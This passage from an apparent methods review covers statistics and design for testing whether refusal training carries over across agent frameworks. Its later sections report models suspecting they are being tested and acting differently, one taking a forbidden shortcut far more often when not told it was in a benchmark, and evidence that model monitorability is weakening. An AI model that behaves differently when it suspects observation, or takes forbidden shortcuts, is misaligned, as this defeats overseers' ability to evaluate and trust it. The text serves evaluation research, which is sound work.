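where $G$ is the gain in each condition. Those 15 points belong to the combination.

Researchers can't assume from the existing evidence that interactions are either large or negligible. Takehi and colleagues found almost no interaction between tools and prompt style, while in Rodríguez and colleagues' tests, visible tools mattered more when the system prompt encouraged tool calls.

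An old and a new version of each of the five layers give $2^5 = 32$ combinations. Testing a balanced half of them is enough to estimate the effect of every layer and every pair if interactions among three or more layers are small. Some combinations make no sense, such as a loop that returns tool results to a model with no tools, so a real design would have gaps. A check that needs fewer tests is to start from the complete new framework and remove one layer at a time. In the example above, adding the tool descriptions to the old framework causes a 5-point drop, but removing them from the new one recovers 20 points, which shows that they interact with other layers.

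### How many requests

For a refusal rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent requests, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains. A rate of 20% on 50 requests, the number in Lee and colleagues' chemistry test, has a standard error of 5.7 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 31%, far too wide to detect most of the differences between frameworks.

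Suppose the true refusal rates in two conditions are 80% and 70%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The number of requests for each condition is then

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.3)}{(0.8 - 0.7)^2} \approx 290.$$

This assumes that each condition gets its own requests, 580 in all. Giving both conditions the same requests, called pairing, usually needs far fewer runs, because some requests are easy to refuse in any framework and pairing cancels out that shared variation. If the model refuses 15% of requests only in the first condition and 5% only in the second, about 150 requests are enough, or 300 runs instead of 580. McNemar's test suits paired data because it uses only the requests on which the two conditions disagree. *evalci* (Chandrahas,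 2026) provides free software for the test and for planning sample sizes.

Comparing two gains takes more data because each gain is the difference between two uncertain rates. Researchers would need about 590 separate requests for each of the four measurements to distinguish a 50-point gain (40% to 90%) from a 40-point gain (30% to 70%). Pairing would reduce this number too.

Ten answers to the same request provide less information than one answer to each of ten different requests. Miller found that on one reading test with several questions per passage, the standard error tripled once the calculation accounted for the grouping. Repeated answers to one request raise the same problem. Repeats still average out some of the randomness in a model's answers. In Miller's example with 198 questions, taking ten answers to each instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect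 from 13.2 to 7.5 points. More repeats would add little, because there would still be only 198 questions.

Testing many frameworks also increases the chance of a false positive. Chandrahas reanalyzed published scores for nine models on a 14,042-question test. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight differences between adjacently ranked models were not statistically significant. Few refusal studies use even a tenth as many requests.

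Kaplan also recommends testing the same model twice under identical conditions, which should show no difference, and training copies on increasing amounts of the behavior being studied to confirm that the measured effect grows. For refusals, the copies could differ in the share of safety examples in their training data. A study that finds no loss in a new framework should report the largest loss it could have missed, much as Gringras did by setting a two-point margin in advance.

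### Inability, scoring and wording

Capability twins, which are harmless tasks that require the same tool skills as the harmful ones, can show whether a model is merely unable to operate a new framework's tools. Researchers should run them before and after safety training, because the training can damage tool use, as it did in two of Nawal and colleagues' models. They should also score failed attempts as a separate category.

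Scoring errors are harder to remove. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they stay the same. This is right for a judge that always adds a few points, but not for one that misses some refusals. Suppose a judge recognizes a share $s$ of real refusals and wrongly labels a share $f$ of other answers as refusals. If the true refusal rate is $p$, the measured rate is

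$$q = f + (s - f)\,p.$$

The measured gain is therefore $(s - f)$ times the true gain. If $s - f$ is 0.90 for short chats but 0.65 for long agent transcripts, a model whose training carried over completely would appear to retain only 0.72 of its gain. Gringras's findings varied with the scorer, which suggests that gaps like this are realistic. People could correct for them by labeling a sample of answers from each framework and estimating $s$ and $f$ separately for each one.

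Changes in wording are the easiest problem to prevent. Gupta and colleagues' matched triples changed the request as well as the tools. Researchers can avoid this by using identically worded requests that make sense with or without tools. They can also phrase each request in several ways, so the result doesn't depend on one wording. Kaplan wrote six versions of most questions and counted each group of six as one independent question.

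### When a model suspects a test

Refusal rates can differ between frameworks just because a model identifies more requests as likely tests in one than in another. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the harmful requests it identifies as likely tests and 50% of the rest, whatever the framework. If it identifies 90% of harmful requests as likely tests in chats but only 20% in agent runs, it will refuse 86% in chats and 58% in agent runs. The 28-point gap would look like lost safety training, although the framework affected only how artificial the requests seemed.

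Suspicion of being tested is now very common in some models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discussed its pre-release tests of recent models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). At that rate, only about 12 of 300 runs would contain no such thoughts, too few for a useful comparison.

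How often a model suspects a test is separate from how much the suspicion changes its behavior. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 has little on how much behavior changes. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference to its results. Telling it what the test measured did change them, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted them in opposite directions.

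A small, tentative experiment on cheating, rather than refusal, found a larger effect from a similar cue. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after a line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The rate for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line partly describes what the benchmark measures, so these results may not contradict OpenAI's.

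Editing a model's activations to remove its suspicion that it is being tested can also remove refusals. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found neurons in QwQ-32B that behaved differently when the model wrote about being in a test. They fixed 30,000 of these neurons at their usual level for other text. On questions where the model hadn't mentioned a test before the edit, refusals still fell from 56.5% to 46.4%, while the same edit to random neurons left them at 54.5%. Overall, the loss of written suspicion explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals, and about half came from the neurons' direct contribution to the refusal direction. A model edited this way may therefore refuse less than it would in real use.

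The same study found that written suspicion was much more common in OLMo 3, an open model, after its final stage of reinforcement learning than after earlier stages. If safety training has a similar effect, part of the gain in the training framework could come from the model getting better at spotting tests. Researchers should therefore measure suspicion before and after training in every framework. Counting written mentions will miss some of it, and may miss more in future. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI's full technical report, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

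A more practical approach is to vary the cues and see whether the retained gain changes. Researchers could add a line stating the purpose of the test to half of the runs in every condition. If the retained gain is about the same with and without the line, suspicion of being tested is a less likely explanation. Researchers can also rate how artificial each request looks, as Kaplan did, finding that the most test-like questions showed at least as much change as the others.

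A framework test would also be more realistic if it started from real agent sessions and inserted the harmful request partway through, after the same preceding work in each framework. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* similarly starts from real conversations with identifying details removed. The request might still reveal that the session is a test, since few real users ask a coding agent for ransomware during a routine bug fix.
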